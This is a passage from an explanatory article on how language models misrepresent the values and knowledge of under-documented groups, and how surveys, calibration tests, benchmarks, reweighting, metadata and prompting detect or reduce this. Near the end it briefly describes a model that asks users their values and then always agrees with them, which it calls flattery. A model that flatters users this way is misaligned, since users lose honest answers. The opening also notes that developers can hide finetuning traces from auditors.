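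Mixing in ordinary text removes the advantage of this habit, because a bias towards cakes makes predictions worse on everything else. Adding one ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer identify the finetuning subject reliably. One of the three models learned the false facts less well, but the drop was much smaller in the other two. A developer can therefore hide most of the trace and keep much of what the finetuning taught, so finding no trace doesn't show that a model is unchanged. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

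Researchers can also compare models from different companies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked for features, or recurring patterns in the internal numbers, that one model has and the other lacks. A feature concerning American exceptionalism appeared in four of six runs, while another, concerning Native Americans, appeared in only one. Such results can suggest where to test a model's answers, but a model can represent a subject distinctively without having a biased opinion about it.

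### Comparing answers with a survey

Any user can ask a model how a population would answer a survey and compare its answers with the real results. This directly catches errors in the averages, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can miss errors in how people's opinions fit together. For example, a simulation could correctly predict how many people want the government to raise taxes on the rich and how many want it to cut welfare spending, but be wrong about how many want both.

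| Share of people who support | Real population | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Only higher taxes | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Only lower spending | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Neither policy | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **Higher taxes, in total** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Lower spending, in total** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both simulations match the real population exactly on each question separately. But the correlation between the two opinions is −0.8 in the real population, 0 in simulation A and +0.8 in simulation B. A party that relied on simulation B would expect 45% of voters to like a programme with both policies, when only 5% do.

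Williams and colleagues tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They simulated each group both by telling the small model Phi-3 which group to represent and by using a version of Phi-3 finetuned on Reddit posts from that group. On individual questions, the finetuned versions came closer to the real answers than the prompted model for eight of the ten groups.

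The researchers then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across the groups, and compared the resulting pattern with the survey's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the prompted model scored 0.16 and the finetuned versions scored 0.09, even though the finetuned versions had done better on single questions. Two random halves of the survey matched each other at 0.999, so noise in the human data can't explain the low scores.

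Unlike the tax example, this study compares groups rather than individuals, because the researchers sampled each answer separately. It also tests only one model, which is small and old. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises other findings, which are mixed. One study found that models predict fairly well which attitudes go together in a population, while another found that simulated people answer too consistently. In a third, a statistical method with no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

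Simulated data can misrepresent the relations between personal characteristics and answers in the same way. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites research in which the link between a characteristic and an answer sometimes had the opposite sign in simulated data. These relations are a harder test than averages, partly because newspapers seldom report them.

Survey comparisons also inherit the survey's faults. Williams and colleagues note that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that Western assumptions influenced its questions. A model could reproduce every answer and still misunderstand what matters most to people in a country where they would have written different questions.

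### Asking the same question in two languages

Asking a model the same question in several languages can reveal gaps without any human data. If the model gives different answers about the same facts, at least one of them is wrong. Waight and colleagues used this method to detect the possible influence of state media. Differences are harder to interpret when the questions are about values. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gave a values questionnaire to JEV, a model that chooses between options without writing text, and had it answer as Saudis and as Americans. In English, JEV reproduced most of the known difference between the two countries along its main direction, but it reproduced less in Arabic, even though one might expect Arabic to bring out more knowledge of Saudi Arabia. In both languages, JEV's full pattern of differences was far from the known one.

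Getting the same answer from a model in different languages is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a gap in the model's knowledge can produce the same wrong answer in every language. For example, the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested failed to distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones in both English and Arabic.

### Does confidence fall where knowledge does?

A model that was less confident about unfamiliar groups would warn users of its own gaps. To test this, researchers ask for a confidence rating with every answer and sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. They then calculate the expected calibration error:

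$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{confidence}(B_k)\big|$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 50% right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 40 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the average is 20 points.

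Translation alone does fairly little damage. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models on the same questions in English and other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence by only 1.8. The mismatch could be much larger, reaching 11.6 points for safety questions in Swahili. A developer can correct for this by setting a separate confidence threshold for each language. But this requires labelled questions in that language, and even then the model could answer only 60% of questions in Tamil at the required accuracy, compared with 85% in English.

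Local knowledge is a bigger problem than language. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi (a major Indian language), and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events. The table gives the calibration errors in points.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
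|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 20.5 | 18.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Local events, in Marathi | 42.1 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 25.5 |

The models' confidence ratings, given before answering, also poorly predicted which local questions they would get right. The AUROC was 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4's ratings were only slightly more predictive on English trivia, with an AUROC of 0.57.

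The local questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to Marathi. One asks which city a party leader was visiting in 2023. Models might be just as overconfident about the travels of a minor politician in Ohio. Kale acknowledges that the two sets of questions differ in more than locality, and a fair comparison would need equally obscure English questions.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages, including English. When models reported more than 90% confidence, most of them were right only 20% to 50% of the time. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers revised or replaced some questions that were easy for three test models. Choosing questions partly because models get them wrong makes models look overconfident.

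A model can reveal some of its gaps by declining to answer, but users can't assume that theirs will. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 39% of the time and gave wrong answers 22% of the time, less often than any of the other 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most right answers, but it almost always attempted an answer and was wrong 30% of the time.

Confidence is even less informative for questions about values. *Calibrated to Whom?* points out that these questions have no correct option and that a model's certainty doesn't measure how far people agree. A model could be 95% confident in an answer that only half of Saudis agree with. JEV was less confident in Arabic, though, which might help to flag answers that rest on less evidence.

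### When the test has the same gap

A benchmark can't reveal a gap that its makers share. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, examined 11 widely used text benchmarks for regional clues in spelling, dates, times and units. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 94% of the questions with such clues followed American conventions. The highest figure is for TruthfulQA, where fewer than 8% of questions contain any clue.

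Spelling and date conventions can affect scores. DROP, a reading test, gives full marks only for an exact match with its answer key. When researchers rewrote correct answers with a different spelling or date format, only a third still got full marks, though the sample was small. In five collections of captioned images, a country's share of mentions correlated strongly with its share of the world economy (0.78). All 16 resources in the study documented where their material came from, but none specified which users the scores were meant to represent.

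Questions from local sources can change which model looks best. Among the same models, one version of Qwen 3.5 ranked second on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in English, and eighth on Chen and colleagues' questions. The researchers found direct English evidence for the answers to only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a benchmark translated from English would have missed nearly all of them. Testing whether a model learned a value or only a surface feature that usually goes with it also requires cases where one appears without the other, which few benchmarks include.

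Many places have no suitable test. *AtlasNLP* (2026) searched a large collection of language-research papers and found no dataset explicitly about 39 of 197 countries, and none for 79% of the combinations of country and task. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked 266 combinations of region and topic and found that 56 had web text but no cultural benchmark, including 11 in the Caribbean. For Chichewa in Malawi, they found only 546 documents and no benchmark on any of the 14 topics. Even British English, with 1.33 billion documents, had no benchmark on eight topics.

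Errors are hardest to detect for groups with little text in the training data and no reliable survey to check the model's answers against. The small amount of text shows that the model must be extrapolating, but not whether it is extrapolating correctly. The model may be confident and give the same answer in every language even when it is wrong.

Someone then has to survey the people themselves, but the first survey can be small. A random sample of 100 people gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, which is enough to show that a model is wrong if it puts support at 80% when it is really 50%. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses small pilot surveys to check how answers relate to each other as well, and finds that models recover these relations less well for some identity groups.

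Drawing that sample at random is the difficult part, because researchers often have no list of a poorly documented group's members. They instead recruit whoever is easiest to reach, such as people who are online, educated and comfortable with strangers' questions. These people are also the most likely to have written whatever text the model learned from. The pilot's results could therefore closely match the model's answers even if both are wrong about the rest of the group.

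## What corrects a skewed sample, and what does it cost?

Pollsters have long corrected skewed samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, and a developer can do the same with documents. Weighting only changes how much influence each of the developer's existing texts has. A developer can also add text in more languages, record where each text came from, or recruit a wider range of raters. The cheapest remedy is to leave the model as it is and tell it whose views to give.

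### Reweighting

In the earlier approval example, group A makes up 80% of the population but writes only 20% of the text. A sample of 1,000 documents would therefore contain about 200 from A and 800 from B. A weight of 4 for each of A's documents and 0.25 for each of B's restores the true shares. But the estimate then depends mostly on A's 200 documents, which makes it noisier. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted documents that would be as precise:

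$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(200 \times 4 + 800 \times 0.25)^2}{200 \times 4^2 + 800 \times 0.25^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250} \approx 308$$

The loss grows quickly as a group gets rarer in the sample. If A had written only 20 of the 1,000 documents, each of those 20 would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 31.

Surveys often lose less than this. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted 1,999 American users of AI assistants by age, education and industry, which left an effective sample of about 1,300. The choice of target population also matters. Everyone in the sample used AI, so weighting them to resemble all American adults would have added bias.

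Kish's formula, like Meng's expression for survey error, is only a rough guide to language models. But training a model on A's documents 16 times as often as on B's adds no information about A, and the model may just memorise them.

Weighting also leaves any bias within groups in place, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes. That is why the weighted estimate in the example is 62.5% when the truth is 38%. With an effective sample of 308, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, far smaller than the 24.5-point error. An analyst can calculate the loss of precision from the weights, as *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) points out, but can't detect the remaining bias from them.

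Weights also can't correct for a group that has no members in the sample. Pollsters sometimes merge such a group with a similar one, but this assumes that the two groups would give the same answers.

### More languages

Text in a group's own language can supply information that weights can't, but a model can learn to write a language well without learning what its speakers value. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three Gemma and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying random people on various topics, then compared the imagined share in favour with real survey results.

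Gemma models with better language skills also matched speakers' values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse. A model's consistency predicted the match better than its language skill did. Even the best match was a correlation of only about 0.4. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones when answering in Dutch, but none were when answering in Portuguese. These trends are tentative because the study tested only three models in each family, none newer than GPT-4o.

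*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) covers far more countries with one model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked it, in the languages of each country's own survey, whether acts such as tax cheating and divorce can be justified. The answers varied between languages but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. Differences between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other countries shrank, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

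The pattern depended on the subject. In almost every language, GPT-4o-mini's answers condemned bribery and tax cheating more strongly than people's answers do. Its answers on abortion, divorce and homosexuality clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than real opinion does. The prompts contained only the survey question and an instruction to answer it, so they drew out the model's default values. The study shows that changing the language doesn't bring out local values, but a model might still have learned them.

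When the prompt names the country, writing it in the local language helps a little. When Eriksson and colleagues tried this for 16 societies in their study of everyday norms, the average correlation with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered 22% to 69% of the missing variation between societies. But in a smaller test that paired each of four societies with each of four languages, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

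English can work better than the local language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found almost identical average scores for cultural sensitivity in English and in local languages, about 47.5%. But models did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. The differences are small, from 0.9 to 6.3 points. *XL-SafetyBench* tentatively attributes this pattern to the fact that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. Reporting bias would have the same effect, since people seldom explain their own customs to each other.

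### Labelling where text came from

A model trained on text about many countries can still give a single answer for all of them. For example, it may answer that the school year starts in September, even though its training data also included the fact that Japanese schools start in April. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels help a model keep facts about different places separate. They trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents, adding each article's web address, country and continent before the text for some models and using only the text for others.

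The main test asked 1,700 questions, each for two countries with different correct answers. A model passed a question if changing the country in the prompt moved its preference towards the right answer in both cases. Models with one billion parameters passed 6.0% of the questions without labels in training and 7.8% with them. Models with three billion passed 21.4% and 24.1%. Tripling the model's size helped far more than adding labels did. Each condition also had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the gain from labels.

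The web address alone provided most of the benefit, and crawlers already record it. The larger labelled model also gained 8.4 points on a test of national opinions, though its gain on a test based on the World Values Survey wasn't statistically significant.

Labels couldn't make up for data that was missing entirely. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, models predicted text from that continent less well, with or without labels.

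Models can also become dependent on labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels on artificial languages were worse at inferring the context from a short prompt. With longer prompts they caught up, and then did better on downstream tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* removes the web-address labels for the last part of training so that the model can handle unlabelled prompts. Users can still steer the model by putting a suitable address, real or invented, before the prompt.

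### Broader preference data

Developers can also widen the group of people who rate a model's answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Each score is linked to a profile of the participant, so researchers can see who preferred what. But all the participants spoke English, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States.

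The later Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries, but 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Its candidate answers also differ from each other by design. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, models' default answers are so alike that raters have little chance to show how their preferences differ.

In June 2026, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to train separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. They started from a general reward model and kept mostly the answer pairs on which a country's raters disagreed with it, since the other pairs had little new to teach. They then gave each pair a weight:

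$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\, 1\right)$$

Here $r_+$ is the general model's score for the answer the raters preferred, $r_-$ is its score for the one they rejected, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scored the rejected answer one point higher, and 0.05 if it scored it three points higher. This limits the influence of rating errors and extreme views, but also of a country's most distinctive opinions.

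The table shows how often two reward models predicted which answer a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries.

| Starting model | No further training | Ordinary training on the country's ratings | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Most of OpenAssistant's improvement came from simply using the country's ratings. The new method added 1.3 points on average, though one version added nearly 7 for Mexico. On pairs where the general model's preference differed from the raters', the best OpenAssistant version matched the raters only 29% of the time. The researchers wanted to avoid too strong a pull towards unusual preferences, but a 29% match is still very limited steering.

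On a separate test that compares scores with public opinion, average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. That average covers four countries, excluding New Zealand and Israel, where the researchers judged that ordinary training had done better.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their data is entirely in English, so Mexican and Chilean raters never judged an answer in Spanish. They also warn that treating each country as a single group can hide minorities within it. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants for inclusion, so a few dozen English-speaking online workers could represent all of Mexico.

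National surveys offer a more representative starting point. Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs of better and worse replies to everyday dilemmas. Training Llama 3.1-8B on one country's pairs reduced the model's distance from that country's cultural profile by up to 27.7%. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found its answers more typical of their country's values. But they saw only the prompts on which the compared models differed most. Language models also wrote the dilemmas, so their stereotypes may have entered the data.

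### Asking for someone else's answer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of prompting a model, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 language-country combinations. The table shows how many points each prompt moved the answers towards the survey results. The answers started 31 to 37 points away from those results, where 100 is the largest possible distance.

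| Model | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked better than asking the model to play a role. Even then, the prompt closed at most about a fifth of the gap between the model's answers and the population's. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

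Having a model role-play a person is a poor way to predict that person's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models real people's demographic details and compared the models' guesses at each person's answers with a simple table of what people with those details usually answer. On American attitudes, the best model only tied the table, at 59% correct. On values in 63 countries, the best model got 28% right and the table 39%. The models were much better at reproducing a whole group's spread of answers, especially when they gave a probability for each option.

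The simulations also exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their politics. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A company that used such simulations to find the group most in favour of something would pick the wrong group at least half the time. More capable models were no better in this study. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, exaggerated the differences between American parties more than the other models tested. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers too consistent.

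Simulated responses can caricature groups even when the model correctly predicts the majority view in every group. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of something. If every simulated person gives their country's majority answer, the difference between the countries grows from 20 points to 100 points.

Adding detail to personas can make simulated countries too similar. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between simulated countries as a percentage of the real differences. When four open models knew only a persona's country, the simulated differences were 184% to 501% of the real ones. With detailed invented biographies, they were 14% to 59%. The biographies usually scored best on standard measures of how well each country's answers matched its survey, so a team relying on those measures would usually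 have chosen the method that understated the differences. However, the researchers drew the biographical details without regard to country, which may explain much of the flattening.

Role-play is more useful when the people in a group mostly agree, according to earlier research cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Demographic details are often poor predictors of an individual's opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which characteristics such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

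### Whose values should a model represent?

All of these remedies need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, with a very wide spread.

One option is a single model that presents many views. It doesn't have to guess what a user believes, and users can see that others disagree and make up their own minds. It may also be practical, since in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, one labelled model trained on all four continents came close to the separate continental models on their own regions' news and did better on the combined test. But somebody still has to choose the views, and the model will describe the least documented groups worst. Some tasks also require a single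 answer. For example, a model that moderates comments must either remove a comment or leave it up.

A model could instead say what it is unsure about and ask the user. This works very well for questions such as when the school year starts, where the user only has to name a country. Asking users about their values also avoids inferring them from nationality or language, which models do inconsistently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that prompts in a user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist, while Gemini seemed to associate them with more personal autonomy.

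A model has to recognize that it lacks information before it can ask the user for it, though, and models' confidence has been least reliable on local questions. Frequent questions also annoy users, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. If a model asks about a user's values and then always agrees with them, it is flattering the user.

The case for several models is that communities could set their own defaults instead of accepting a distant company's. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether separate models are better than one, but their results suggest that the approach is technically feasible. They also point out that existing regional models often use the local language but still reflect American values.

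The main difficulty is deciding who the community is. *VISPA* (2026) argues that a small set of predefined community models loses distinctions between values. A model trained to match Indian opinion would mostly follow the majority, and a model that presents several views might better serve Indians who disagree with that majority.

This matters most when a community's majority view conflicts with the rights of some of its members. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' survey answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. BLOOM and Qwen were less aligned with WEIRD values, and their answers were more culturally varied but 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. These are older models that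 also differ in size and post-training, so weaker safety training could explain some of the gap.

Developers could use human rights charters to limit a model's default values without changing its estimates of what people value, so that it still reports accurately how many people hold a view that conflicts with them. The women affected by such a view belong to the community too, and because some of the charters come from outside the West, the limit wouldn't be purely Western. But the charters are written in general terms, so a developer would still have to decide what they require in a particular conversation.
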